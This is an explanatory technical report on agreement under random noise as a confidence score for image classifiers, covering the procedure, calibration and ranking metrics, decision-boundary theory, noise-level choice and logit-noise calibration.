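# Agreement under random noise as a confidence score for image classifiers

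## What is an agreement score, and what is it supposed to tell us?

An agreement score measures how often an image classifier gives the same label after random noise is added to an image. The classifier labels the original image and many noisy copies, and the score is the fraction of copies that get the same label as the original. If 17 out of 20 copies do, the score is 0.85. Engineers use the score as a measure of confidence because they assume that a label is more likely to be correct if it stays the same under noise. The score is calculated without using the image's correct label, so other evidence is needed to support that assumption.

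### From picture to label

An image classifier is a program, today nearly always a neural network, that assigns each picture to one of a fixed list of classes. The network turns the pixel values into one raw score per class, called a logit. The softmax function then converts the logits into positive numbers that add up to 1:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

Here $z_k$ is the logit for class $k$ and $K$ is the number of classes. Suppose a network with three classes produces the logits 2 for "cat", 1 for "fox" and 0 for "owl". Softmax turns these into 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The label is "cat", the class with the largest value. That value, 0.67, is the softmax confidence. The gap between the two highest logits, here 1, is the logit margin.

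Test-set accuracy measures how often a classifier is right on average, which is little help in judging its output for a single image. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (Kalita and Singh, 2026) gives the examples of a radiology triage tool and an inspection camera, where the system must either act on the output for each image or pass the case to a person. A confidence score makes that choice possible. In *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification* (2026), for instance, the classifier keeps its most confident predictions and defers the rest.

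Softmax confidence is the obvious candidate because it requires no computation beyond the run that produced the label. But it comes from only one version of the picture, so it doesn't directly show how a small, harmless change would have affected the label. Some commercial classifiers also don't release it. Pitas and Arbel (2024), in *Just rotate it! Uncertainty estimation in closed-source models via multiple queries*, start from the case where the user gets only a label and, after a single query, has no better option than to trust it fully. An agreement score can still be computed in this case because it needs only labels.

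### The procedure

1. Run the classifier on the untouched image and note the label. This is the clean prediction.
2. For every pixel value, draw a random number from a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve) centred on zero. Its standard deviation σ is the noise level, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1.
3. Add these numbers to the image. Set any result below 0 to 0 and any result above 1 to 1.
4. Run the same classifier on the noisy copy and note its label.
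5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 with fresh noise until there are $n$ noisy labels.
6. Divide the number of noisy labels that equal the clean prediction by $n$.

In symbols, with $f(x)$ for the label that the classifier gives to image $x$:

$$A(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\left[f(x+\varepsilon_i) = f(x)\right], \qquad \varepsilon_i \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I)$$

The bracket equals 1 when the two labels match and 0 when they differ. The formula leaves out the clipping in step 3. *RRISE* (2026), a paper on estimating how much disturbance a classifier can withstand, uses clipping in its experiments to keep noisy images within the valid range. Clipping prevents a fully black pixel from getting darker, so the noise in very dark or very bright areas is no longer quite Gaussian.

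Noise levels differ widely between studies. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of tiny photographs in ten classes, *RRISE* uses a noise level of 0.25, a quarter of the range from black to white. Kalita and Singh use 0.01, which nobody would notice on most screens. An agreement score therefore means very little without its noise level. The number of noisy copies also matters, mainly because it determines the amount of computation, since $n$ copies take $n+1$ runs of the classifier and softmax confidence takes one.

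Suppose the classifier labels a photograph "cat", then labels 17 of 20 noisy copies "cat" and the other 3 "fox". The agreement score is 17/20 = 0.85. If the classifier had labeled the clean photograph "fox" and the noisy labels were the same, only 3 copies would match and the agreement score would be 0.15. The majority share, the fraction of noisy copies that receive the most frequent label, is 0.85 in both cases.

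The second case can arise when the original image lies in a small region of pixel patterns that the classifier labels "fox", surrounded by a much larger "cat" region. A system that outputs "fox" with a confidence of 0.85 would then be reporting the support for "cat" as confidence in "fox". A designer could output "cat" instead, but that would mean using a different classifier, the smoothed classifier from *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019), which returns the label most probable under the noise. The smoothed classifier has its own accuracy, and the majority share is its natural confidence score.

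The agreement score can also reach 0, while the majority share can't fall below 0.1 when there are ten classes. *Consistency Calibration* (Tao, Guo and colleagues, 2024) gives a formula for the share of altered copies assigned to each class. The share for the class predicted on the clean image is the agreement score, and the largest share is the majority share.

### Stability, correctness and calibration

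The agreement score measures how stable a classifier's prediction is when random noise is added to an image. It depends on the classifier, the image and the noise level, and can be computed without knowing what the image shows. Checking whether the prediction is correct requires the true label. Kalita and Singh describe accuracy as agreement with the true label and consistency as the model's agreement with itself. A wrong prediction can also persist under the noise, and this is called a stable error.

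Calibration is a property of a score over many predictions. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (Lane, 2025) gives the standard example of ten predictions that each have a confidence of 0.7. If seven of them are right, the classifier is perfectly calibrated on those ten. A single prediction can't be calibrated at 0.7, because it is either right or wrong.

A classifier that answers "cat" to every picture shows how the three differ. Suppose we test it on 100 pictures, 30 of which contain cats. Every agreement score is 1, so stability is perfect, yet 70 predictions are wrong. Read as a probability, the score is badly miscalibrated, because it implies 100% accuracy when the actual accuracy is 30%. If we replace every score with 0.3, calibration becomes perfect, but the same 70 predictions are wrong and the score can't be used to identify them.

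The literature uses "calibrated" in more than one sense. Tao and colleagues call a model perfectly calibrated when its softmax probabilities equal the label shares it produces under suitable small perturbations. A classifier that answered "cat" to every image with a softmax confidence of 1 would meet this definition, because it doesn't depend on whether the predictions are correct. This report uses calibration in the usual sense of a match between a model's confidence and the share of its predictions that are correct.

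### How to grade a confidence score

Researchers evaluate a confidence score on a test set with known labels. Some common measures use only the order of the scores, while others use each score as the probability that the classifier's label is correct. Five invented images, sorted by agreement score, are enough to illustrate all of these measures.

| Image | Agreement score | Clean prediction | Coverage so far | Risk so far |
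|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | right | 20% | 0% |
| B | 0.9 | right | 40% | 0% |
| C | 0.8 | wrong | 60% | 33% |
| D | 0.6 | right | 80% | 25% |
| E | 0.4 | wrong | 100% | 40% |

In error detection, **AUROC** (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a randomly chosen correct prediction has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Three correct and two wrong predictions make six pairs. The correct prediction scores higher in five of them, all except D and C, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. A perfect score has an AUROC of 1, and a random score has an AUROC of 0.5.

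Tied scores count as half a win. Ties matter more for agreement than for softmax confidence because twenty copies allow only 21 different scores, and many easy images get the highest one. On STL-10, another collection of photographs in ten classes, Kalita and Singh made six altered copies of each image, and every model kept its clean prediction on at least 97% of the copies on average. Each changed label lowers an image's score by 1/6, so at least 82% of the images must have tied at 1, and the score cannot rank those images against each other.

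**The risk-coverage curve** is closer to how the score is used in practice. A user accepts predictions from the top of the list down. Coverage is the share of predictions accepted so far, and risk is the share of errors among them. In the table, accepting A and B gives 40% coverage at zero risk, and adding C raises the risk to a third. The area under the curve (AURC) is the average of the five risks, which is 0.20. Lower is better, and the best possible value here is 0.13, because even a perfect ordering includes the two errors at the end. For tied scores, *ShiftGuard* (2026), a study of risk control in image classification, uses the expected risk if the tied images were in random order.

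Two rankings with the same AUROC can have different AURCs. If the two errors are ranked first and last, the AUROC is 0.5 and the AURC is 0.50. If they are ranked second and fourth, the AUROC is still 0.5, but the AURC falls to 0.35. The first ranking has the higher AURC because an error at the top of the list stays in the accepted set at every coverage level. *On the Reliability and Stability of Selective Methods in Malware Classification Tasks* (2025) prefers measures from the AURC family for this reason, since equal AUROCs can hide confident errors. *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (2024) argues that AURC gives such errors too much weight. Which view is right depends on how harmful a confident error is, and readers don't have to choose between the measures if a study reports both.

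**Expected calibration error (ECE)** takes the numbers at face value. It sorts $N$ predictions into groups $B_m$ of similar confidence and averages the gap between accuracy and mean confidence, weighting each group by its size:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\,\mathrm{accuracy}(B_m) - \mathrm{confidence}(B_m)\,\bigr|$$

If A, B and C form one group and D and E another, the first group has a mean score of 0.9 and an accuracy of 0.67, a gap of 0.23. The second has a mean score of 0.5 and an accuracy of 0.5, so it has no gap. The average of the gaps, weighted by group size, is an ECE of 0.14. With three groups (A and B, C and D, E alone), the same five images give an ECE of 0.18, so ECE values are comparable only when the grouping is the same. Kalita and Singh use 15 groups of equal width, as does *ShiftGuard*.

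**The Brier score** does not use groups. It is the average squared difference between the confidence and the result, where a right prediction counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. For the five images the squares are 0, 0.01, 0.64, 0.16 and 0.16, which average 0.19. Lower is again better. Image C, where the classifier was confident and wrong, accounts for about two thirds of the total. This version scores only the confidence in the chosen label. Lane gives the fuller version, which sums the squared differences over all classes.

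A score can rank predictions well without being well calibrated, and the reverse is also possible. Halving all five agreement scores keeps their order, so AUROC and AURC do not change, but the ECE rises from 0.14 to 0.23. Giving all five images a score of 0.6, the overall accuracy, lowers the ECE to zero, but the AUROC is then 0.5 because a constant score cannot separate correct predictions from errors. The Brier score also depends on that separation, so it worsens from 0.19 to 0.24. A claim that agreement "improves confidence" can therefore mean better ranking or better calibration, depending on the measure used.

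### From trained detectors to counting labels

Researchers were using altered copies to check classifiers before the plain count was introduced. In *Confidence from Invariance to Image Transformations*, Bahat and Shakhnarovich (2018) expected everyday alterations of a picture to change correct decisions less than wrong ones. They made five copies of each image: a mirror image, a blurred copy, a grey one, one with stronger contrast and one with altered brightness (a gamma correction). They then trained a second, small neural network, the detector, to predict whether the classifier was wrong about the original image, using the logits for the original and all five copies. They trained the detector on images outside the classifier's training set, because a classifier makes fewer mistakes on images it was trained on.

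On STL-10, for a classifier with 72% accuracy, softmax confidence reached an AUROC of 0.806 and the full detector reached 0.846. A detector given only the original image's logits reached 0.814, so the altered copies added the remaining 0.032. Bahat and Shakhnarovich also measured stability without a trained detector, by how much the softmax output changed between an image and an altered copy. The AUROC was 0.809 for the mirror image, about the same as softmax confidence, and only 0.708 for the grey copy.

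Two years later, Bahat and Shakhnarovich (2020) dropped the detector. In *Classification Confidence Estimation with Test-Time Data-Augmentation*, they averaged the softmax outputs over the original image and a set of shifted, mirrored, zoomed or slightly rotated copies, and used the average for the predicted class as the confidence. Running a classifier on altered versions of one image and combining the outputs is called test-time augmentation. Their most striking result was on photographs of house numbers, where coverage at a 1% error rate among accepted predictions was 17% with softmax confidence and 56% with the averaged score. However, softmax confidence was unusually poor on that dataset. On ImageNet, a large benchmark of realistic photographs, the gain at the same error rate was 1.7 percentage points.

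Averaging softmax values keeps information that counting labels discards. If noise lowers the softmax value for "cat" from 0.99 to 0.51, the label doesn't change, so the copy still counts as full agreement, but the average falls. Counting came back into use because it needs only the labels. Pitas and Arbel illustrate it with three altered copies of one picture, two labeled "giraffe" and one "gorilla", which they read as roughly 67% confidence. Their baseline assigned 100% confidence to every prediction, which gives an AUROC of 0.5 by construction and is far easier to beat than softmax confidence. Tao and colleagues replaced softmax probabilities with the share of copies given each label, even where the softmax output was available.

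Kalita and Singh also count labels, across six mild alterations including Gaussian noise. They ask for a harder comparison than most earlier work made. Every copy requires another run of the classifier, and they think this extra computation is justified only if the count provides information that the clean output does not.

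## Why would a label that survives noise be more likely to be right?

For one simple kind of classifier, the expected agreement score depends only on the noise level and the image's distance from the decision boundary, the surface where the classifier's label changes. This gives a reason to expect stable labels to be correct more often, but only if the classifier's errors are concentrated near the boundary.

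### A linear classifier with two classes

Treat an image as a long list of pixel values, $x$. A linear classifier multiplies each value by a fixed weight and adds up the products and a constant. It outputs "cat" if the total, $w^\top x + b$, is positive and "fox" if it is negative. The boundary, where the total is zero, is perfectly flat, and its distance from the image is

$$m = \frac{|w^\top x + b|}{\lVert w \rVert}$$

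The distance between two images is the square root of the summed squared differences between their pixel values. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 of these values (32 × 32 pixels in three colours). A distance of 0.5 could mean a change of about 0.009 in every value, or a change of 0.5, half the brightness range, in just one value.

Noise moves the image in a random direction, but only the part of the movement perpendicular to the boundary can change the label. Call that part $u$, counted as positive when it points away from the boundary. It is a weighted sum of independent Gaussian numbers, so it is Gaussian too, and its standard deviation is exactly σ however many pixels the image has. The label changes when the noise moves the image towards the boundary by more than $m$. The expected agreement score is therefore

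$$A = \Pr(u > -m) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{m}{\sigma}\right)$$

where $\Phi(t)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $t$. For an image at distance 0.5, the score is Φ(2) = 0.977 at a noise level of 0.25 and Φ(1) = 0.841 at a noise level of 0.5. A count over twenty copies will scatter around these values. An image almost on the boundary has an expected score of 0.5, the lowest possible for this classifier.

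The logit margin of this classifier is $m$ times a constant, so agreement and softmax confidence rank all images in the same order. The extra runs can improve the ranking only for a more complicated classifier.

### Where the errors have to be

The formula depends on the image's distance to the model's boundary, but not on where the true boundary is. Suppose the model's boundary is at position 0 on a line, and our image is at 0.5, on the "cat" side. If the true boundary is also at 0, the label is right. If the true boundary is at 1, everything between 0 and 1 is really a fox, so the label is wrong. The expected score at a noise level of 0.25 is 0.977 in both cases.

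Agreement therefore tracks correctness only if wrong predictions tend to lie closer to the model's boundary than correct ones do. That depends on how the model goes wrong. If the true boundary is at 0.1, all the errors lie between 0 and 0.1, and their expected scores run from 0.5 to 0.66. A user who rejects every score up to 0.66 avoids all of them, but also rejects some correct predictions just across the model's boundary. If the true boundary is at 1, the errors have scores as high as 0.99997, and no useful threshold removes them all.

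The assumption is plausible when the model has roughly the right boundary and its remaining mistakes are on borderline images, but not when the model is wrong about a whole group of images, because most of that group may lie far from the boundary. Levene and Harris (2026), in *Robustness of neural networks to random noise perturbations of their inputs*, make the related point that measuring robustness makes no sense if the model doesn't fit the data well.

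Researchers rarely know where the true boundary is. Kindermans and Staats (2022), in *When adversarial examples are excusable*, got around this by generating drawings of curves and training a network to classify whether each curve crosses itself. A program can compute the correct answer from the curve's coordinates. After training on 66 million drawings, the network reached 98.75% accuracy. Kindermans and Staats then altered the parameters behind each test drawing until the correct answer changed. The smallest alteration they tried was enough for 53% of the network's errors, compared with 6% of ordinary drawings. So with very large amounts of accurately labeled data, most mistakes can be on objectively hard cases.

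That supports only part of the assumption, because agreement depends on the model's boundary in pixel space. Kindermans and Staats searched for small pixel changes that would alter the same network's labels. Changes with a total length of 0.15, which are very hard to see, cut accuracy from 98.75% to 12.86%, and they worked on easy drawings as well as hard ones. So an image can be close to the model's boundary even when it is far from the true one. When they added Gaussian noise to the training images, far fewer of these changes succeeded, and those that did were mostly on drawings near the true boundary.

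Two studies estimated how far images lie from the model's decision boundary. Computing the exact distance in a deep network is infeasible, so both used algorithms to search for the smallest change to an image that alters its label. The size of that change is an upper limit on the distance, since a smaller one may exist. Mickisch, Assion and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks*, found that wrongly classified images were significantly closer to the boundary than correctly classified ones. They worked mainly with small greyscale images of clothing and handwritten digits, and caution that the result needs checking on harder tasks.

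They also suggest that training pushes the boundary towards misclassified images, because it penalises wrong predictions and moving the boundary can bring those images onto the right side. Images still misclassified when training stops would then lie close to the boundary. This applies most directly to training images, since test images have no effect on training.

In *Improving Calibration through the Relationship with Adversarial Robustness*, Qin, Wang and colleagues (2020) sorted test images by distance to the boundary and divided them into ten groups of equal size. Accuracy rose with distance on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (a similar collection with 100 classes) and ImageNet, as it must for agreement to work as a confidence score. Softmax confidence also rose with distance, so the result doesn't establish that agreement would find errors that softmax confidence misses. It suggests there might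 be room for improvement near the boundary, where softmax confidence was generally most inflated, although the closest group on ImageNet was fairly well calibrated.

Distance from the boundary also varies for reasons that may have little to do with correctness. Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2024), in *Characterizing Data Point Vulnerability via Average-Case Robustness*, compared CIFAR-10 images with high and low estimated agreement. High-agreement images tended to be bright, with an object that stood out from its background, while low-agreement images had neutral colours and little contrast. A vivid image could therefore keep its label under noise whether or not the label is right. Agreement was also much higher for frogs than for airplanes, so a wrong "frog" label could outrank a correct "airplane" label, even if errors lie nearer the boundary than correct labels within each class.

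### More than two classes

With $K$ classes, the predicted class has a separate boundary with each of its $K-1$ rivals, and the label survives only if the noise crosses none of them. For a linear classifier, the distance to the boundary with rival $i$ is the logit gap divided by the length of the difference between the two weight vectors:

$$m_i = \frac{z_t - z_i}{\lVert w_t - w_i \rVert}$$

Here $t$ is the predicted class. It is tempting to work out the probability of crossing each boundary and add them up. But some noisy copies end up beyond two boundaries at once, and the sum counts them twice. Han and colleagues solve this with the multivariate normal distribution:

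$$A = \Phi_R\!\left(\frac{m_1}{\sigma}, \dots, \frac{m_{K-1}}{\sigma}\right)$$

$\Phi_R$ is the probability that $K-1$ standard normal variables with correlation matrix $R$ are all below the listed values. The correlation for two rivals is the cosine of the angle between the perpendiculars to their boundaries. With two classes there is only one variable, and the formula reduces to Φ(m/σ).

Suppose a "cat" image is 0.25 from the "fox" boundary and 0.25 from the "owl" boundary, and the noise level is 0.25. The noise crosses each boundary with a probability of 15.9%. Adding the two gives 31.7%, which would put agreement at 0.683. The correct value depends on how the boundaries lie:

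| Position of the two boundaries | Correlation | Expected agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Parallel, on opposite sides of the image | −1 | 0.683 |
| At right angles | 0 | 0.708 |
| Perpendiculars 60° apart | 0.5 | 0.745 |
| In the same place | 1 | 0.841 |

Adding the two crossing probabilities is correct only in the top row, where no copy can be beyond both boundaries. When the boundaries are at right angles, the crossings are independent, so we can multiply the two survival probabilities. Neither method works in general. Both boundaries depend on the weights for "cat", which tends to make the crossings correlated. For example, the correlation is 0.5 if the three weight vectors have equal length and are at right angles to each other. Han and colleagues found that the boundaries of real classifiers were far from independent.

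Agreement therefore depends on how many rival labels are close as well as on the distance to the nearest one, whereas the logit margin uses only the runner-up. An image at distance 0.5 from a single rival has an expected agreement of 0.977 at a noise level of 0.25. With nine rivals at that distance and independent crossings, expected agreement falls to 0.81.

### What curvature changes

In a deep network, unlike a linear classifier, the logits change faster around some images than around others, so the same logit gap can correspond to different distances from the decision boundary. The boundary can also curve, in which case even the exact distance may give the wrong score.

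Two extreme shapes illustrate this for CIFAR-10 at a noise level of 0.25. In the first, the classifier outputs "cat" only inside a ball of radius 5 centred on the image. A typical noisy copy is about 13.9 away from the image, so nearly every copy is outside the ball and the score is close to 0, whereas a flat boundary at distance 5 would give a score of almost exactly 1. In the second, a thin spike where the classifier outputs "fox" comes within 0.1 of the image. Hardly any copies land in the spike, so the score is close to 1, whereas a flat boundary at that distance would give a score of 0.66.

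The ball is an extreme version of the case in which a classifier labels a photograph "fox" but most of its noisy copies "cat". With flat boundaries this could happen only by chance, because "fox" would beat "cat" on at least half the copies on average. The spike is closer to what some theories propose for adversarial examples, which are images altered by tiny, deliberately chosen changes that produce a wrong label. *Persistent Classification* (2024) notes that many theoretical models rely on high curvature or sharp corners to explain how these examples can be so close to ordinary images. It also describes earlier work which concluded that sampling nearby points was likely to detect them better than measuring only the distance to the boundary.

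Real networks seem closer to the flat case than to either extreme, at least for noise. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) measured the noise level at which 1% of noisy copies of each test image were misclassified. If the boundary were flat, the nearest error would be 2.33 times that noise level away. The paper compared this prediction with the distance to the nearest error found by a search. For several CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks, most images were close to the prediction. The largest departure was in a network trained on adversarial examples, whose errors were further away than predicted.

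Individual images can still differ greatly from what a flat boundary would predict. At a noise level of 0.08, an ImageNet network labeled 0.1% of the noisy copies of a panda photograph "miniature poodle". If the boundary were flat, the nearest image with that label would be at a distance of 0.246, and Ford and colleagues found one at 0.189. But they also found that a change of only 0.024 produced the label "indri", a kind of lemur. For this photograph, the share of copies with one wrong label predicted the distance to that label fairly well, but not the distance to the nearest boundary.

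The error of the flat approximation depends on the noise level and the curvature. For boundaries described by quadratic equations, Han and colleagues proved an upper bound on this error that grows with the noise level and with the ratio of the curvature to the slope. In their tests on a CIFAR-10 network, the approximation was also most accurate under weak noise. It stayed accurate under stronger noise when they had trained the network to respond less sharply to changes in its input. Where the approximation is accurate, it can replace the thousands of noisy copies that a precise count requires.

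### Random noise and worst-case changes

The worst-case perturbation, which is the shortest change that alters a label, goes straight towards the nearest boundary. Gaussian noise is spread over every direction in pixel space. In an image with $d$ pixel values, the noise has a standard deviation of σ in each of $d$ perpendicular directions, so its total length is about σ√d. Only one of those directions leads straight to a given flat boundary, so the noise moves the image towards or away from that boundary by about σ, or 1/√d of its total length.

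On CIFAR-10, √d is about 55, so the part of the noise that moves an image directly toward or away from the boundary is typically less than 2% of the noise's total length. The image from the start is 0.5 from a flat boundary, and the noise level is 0.25. A typical noisy copy is 13.9 from the original, nearly 28 times the distance to the boundary, yet 97.7% of copies keep their label.

Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise*, compared the length of random noise needed to change the label with a fixed probability to the length of a worst-case perturbation, which is the distance to the boundary. The ratio grows in proportion to √d. For a two-class linear classifier, Gaussian noise and a 15% chance of a flip, it is about 0.97√d. They proved that the scaling also holds when the boundary is only approximately flat near the image, meaning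 that it fits between two parallel planes.

Franceschi and colleagues checked the result on 30,000 ImageNet photographs with VGG-19, a deep network, using noise that affected only nearly white pixels. At a 15% flip rate, the ratio was mostly between half and twice √d, as the theory predicted. In pictures with many white pixels, the noise sometimes had to be longer still. They suggest this is because white pixels are often part of the background, so noise confined to them no longer has a random direction relative to the boundary.

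A high agreement score is therefore weak evidence that no small change could alter the label. Ford and colleagues give the example of a linear classifier that misclassifies 1% of noisy copies at a noise level of 0.1. For images the size of CIFAR-10's, the copies are typically 5.54 away from the original, but the nearest error is only 0.23 away. At the noise level of 0.01 that Kalita and Singh used, an image only 0.023 from a flat boundary has an expected score of 0.99.

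## How strong should the noise be, and of what kind?

The noise level determines which images an agreement score can separate. If the noise is much weaker than the distances to the decision boundary, nearly every image keeps its label on every noisy copy and scores 1. If the noise is much stronger, the classifier can no longer recognise the picture, and its labels mostly reflect how it responds to noise. The useful range lies in between and depends on the classifier and dataset.

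### Too little noise and too much

The two-class linear classifier illustrates both problems. Its expected agreement score is Φ(m/σ), where m is the image's distance from the boundary. The table gives the scores of three images at six noise levels.

| Noise level σ | Image at distance 0.1 | Image at distance 0.5 | Image at distance 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 0.1 | 0.841 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
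| 0.25 | 0.655 | 0.977 | 1.000 |
| 0.5 | 0.579 | 0.841 | 0.977 |
| 1 | 0.540 | 0.691 | 0.841 |
| 5 | 0.508 | 0.540 | 0.579 |

At a noise level of 0.01, all three images tie. Even an image only 0.03 from the boundary would keep its label on all twenty copies 97% of the time. At a noise level of 5, the expected scores differ by at most 0.07. A score from twenty copies typically differs from its expected value by about 0.11, so chance would often reverse the images' order.

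More noise never changes the order of the expected scores here, only the gaps between them. For images at distances $a$ and $b$, the gap is widest when

$$\sigma = \sqrt{\frac{b^2 - a^2}{2\ln(b/a)}}$$

The best noise level for a pair of images always lies between their distances $a$ and $b$. It is 0.27 for distances of 0.1 and 0.5, and 0.74 for distances of 0.5 and 1.0, so no single noise level is best for every pair. To find errors, the noise should be roughly as large as the distances at which both correct and wrong predictions occur.

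Strong noise can do more damage in a deep network. Suppose a network labels almost any very noisy picture "owl". Every image it labels "owl" without noise then scores close to 1, and every image it labels "cat" or "fox" scores close to 0. The score now depends on which label the network chose and hardly at all on whether that label is right.

### Matching the noise to the overlap between classes

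Ranking predictions requires only a gap between scores, but for a score of 0.9 to mean a 90% chance of being right, the noise must have a particular strength. Tao and colleagues examined this with artificial data. They drew two overlapping groups of points in a plane from Gaussian distributions of the same shape, and trained a network on a million points from each group. A point in the overlap could belong to either group, and the formulas for the two distributions give the exact probability of each.

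They then estimated that probability for 100,000 test points without using the formulas. First they averaged the correctness of predictions with similar softmax confidence. This worked best with the nine points closest in confidence, where the average error was 0.57%. When they instead added Gaussian noise to each point 100 times and counted the labels, the average error fell to about 0.3% at the best noise strength.

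A short calculation shows why counting can work so well on these data. Take the simplest version, with two equally common round groups that have a standard deviation of $s$ in every direction and centres a distance $D$ apart. The best boundary is the straight line halfway between them. At distance $m$ from it, the probability that a point belongs to the group on its own side is

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-Dm/s^2}}$$

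The expected agreement score is $\Phi(m/\sigma)$. This score and the true probability both rise from 0.5 to 1 as $m$ grows, and they differ by less than 0.01 everywhere if $\sigma$ is about $1.7\,s^2/D$. With $s = 1$ and $D = 2$, that gives $\sigma \approx 0.85$, and a point at distance 0.5 has an expected score of 0.72, against a true probability of 0.73. The same point would score 0.98 with $\sigma = 0.25$ and 0.57 with $\sigma = 3$. Weak noise therefore produces overconfidence even when the classifier has the right boundary, and groups that overlap more need stronger noise.

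Conditions are rarely this good for photographs. The network must have learned roughly the right boundary, which is plausible with two million training points in two dimensions. Tao and colleagues could also identify the best noise strength because they knew the true probabilities. Most of their test points must also have been easy, because nine neighbours can only give shares in steps of one ninth, and an average error of 0.57% is then possible only if most points lie well away from the overlap.

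### A turning point on photographs

For photographs, Tao and colleagues began with random cropping and mirroring instead of pixel noise. They used a ResNet-50, a common deep network, trained on CIFAR-10 images altered in these two ways. They made 100 randomly cropped and mirrored copies of each test image and used the share of copies given each label as the confidence in that label. This already gave a much lower ECE than softmax confidence.

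Random colour changes reduced the ECE further, with little effect on accuracy. Up to a certain strength, they gave a better result than temperature scaling, a standard correction that divides all logits by one number fitted to labeled images. Beyond a strength of 0.1, accuracy fell and the ECE rose sharply. Adding blur made both worse. Tao and colleagues suggest that the stronger alterations distorted the images too much for the network to recognise them. The value 0.1 is on the scale of the colour changes and is not a value of σ.

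At the other end of the curve, with no alteration, every copy gets the same label, so every score is 1 and the ECE equals the error rate. For this network that would be 5.0%, slightly worse than the 4.3% of softmax confidence. The ECE of agreement improves only once the alterations change some labels.

### Adding the noise inside the network

To save computation, Tao and colleagues then ran the network only once, on the clean image, and added the noise either to the features (the list of numbers that the last part of the network converts into logits) or to the logits themselves. With logit noise, each "copy" only requires finding the largest noisy logit. They call the method consistency calibration.

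The main experiments used 1,000 noisy copies of the logits, with the type and strength of noise that gave the lowest ECE on a separate set of labeled images. The table gives the resulting ECE in percent for some of the networks. ViT-B/32 is a vision transformer, a different design from ResNet-50.

| Dataset | Network | Softmax confidence | Temperature scaling | Logit noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
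| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-50 | 4.34 | 1.38 | 0.78 |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-50 | 17.52 | 5.71 | 1.25 |
| ImageNet | ResNet-50 | 3.76 | 2.09 | 1.53 |
| ImageNet | ViT-B/32 | 6.40 | 3.76 | 1.72 |

Logit noise had the lowest ECE in 14 of the 16 combinations of dataset and network in the main comparison. In the other two, both with ViT-B/32, a method that calibrates groups of similar images separately did better. Uniform noise, which is equally likely to take any value within fixed limits, beat Gaussian noise on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, but Gaussian noise was better on ImageNet.

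These are good calibration results, but logit noise can't show how the network would respond to a changed picture, because the score, like softmax confidence, uses only the logits from the clean image. With two classes and Gaussian noise of standard deviation $s$ on each logit, the expected score is Φ(gap/(s√2)), where the gap is the logit margin, so it ranks images exactly as softmax confidence does. With more classes the order can change, because the two methods weight the lower-ranked classes differently.

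Temperature scaling is a form of logit noise. If the noise on each logit comes from a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve, each label's expected share of the noisy predictions equals its softmax probability after dividing the logits by the noise scale. Gaussian or uniform noise changes the curve that turns logits into confidence, and the lower ECE suggests that the new curve often fits better.

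Tao and colleagues explain the improvement using CIFAR-10 predictions with a softmax confidence above 99%. The gap between the two highest logits was much larger for correct predictions than for wrong ones, but softmax compressed both groups into the range between 99% and 100%. With two classes, for example, softmax converts logit gaps of 5 and 10 to confidences of 0.993 and 0.99995. Adding Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 5 to each logit gives 0.76 and 0.92 instead. This can greatly improve calibration, but it keeps the same order, and the difference was already present in the logit margin. Tao and colleagues did not report AUROC or AURC, so their results don't establish that logit noise finds errors that softmax confidence misses.

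Logit noise also worsened one of Tao and colleagues' measures, negative log-likelihood, which very heavily penalises giving the true class a probability near zero. On ImageNet it was 46% higher with logit noise than with the unmodified softmax output of ResNet-50. They attribute this to reduced confidence in correct predictions. Estimating probabilities by counting probably also contributes, because a class predicted for none of the 1,000 noisy copies gets a probability of zero, even if it is the true class.

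They also compared adding the noise at different places, using 32 copies and a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10. The ECE was 1.10% with altered images, 0.73% with noisy logits and 0.53% with noise added after the last of the four main blocks of layers. So most of the reduction in ECE did not require running the network on altered images.

Noise after any of the first three blocks cut accuracy to about 10%, the level of guessing among ten classes, and raised the ECE to around 50%. With accuracy that low, an ECE of 50% means the majority share was probably about 0.6 on average, so the network often gave noisy copies the same wrong label. Weak enough noise must do better, since the ECE is 5% with no noise. These results therefore show only the effect of excessive noise, and gentler noise in the early layers may still work.

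### Classifiers trained on noisy images

Most classifiers are trained on clean photographs. Cohen and colleagues point out that at moderately high noise levels there is practically no overlap between natural images and noisy ones, so such a classifier can't be expected to label the noisy copies correctly. Its low agreement scores are hard to interpret, because the image may be close to the boundary between two classes, or the network may just classify noisy images poorly.

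Cohen and colleagues therefore added Gaussian noise to the training images, at the level they later used for the copies. This makes stronger noise usable, with some loss of accuracy. On ImageNet, their smoothed classifiers were right 67% of the time at a noise level of 0.25, 57% at 0.5 and 44% at 1.0. In tests by Tao and colleagues, an ordinary network of the same design reached 76% on clean images, though on a different selection of ImageNet pictures.

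A team with an ordinary classifier can keep it and use weak noise, or retrain it on noisy images so that the score works under stronger noise, though the classifier will then make more errors. Retraining doesn't guarantee better error detection, because a network that has learned to ignore noise may keep its wrong labels as reliably as its correct ones, and its scores can tie at 1 again. The team therefore needs to test the noise level for the copies separately after retraining.

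### Resizing, clipping and tuning

The same value of σ can mean different amounts of noise, depending on when the noise is added. Suppose software shrinks a 224 × 224 photograph to 56 × 56 by averaging blocks of 16 pixels. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 falls to 0.125 if it is added before the shrinking, because independent random errors partly cancel, but stays at 0.5 if it is added afterwards. For a related reason, Cohen and colleagues note that high-resolution images can tolerate more noise before their recognisable content disappears.

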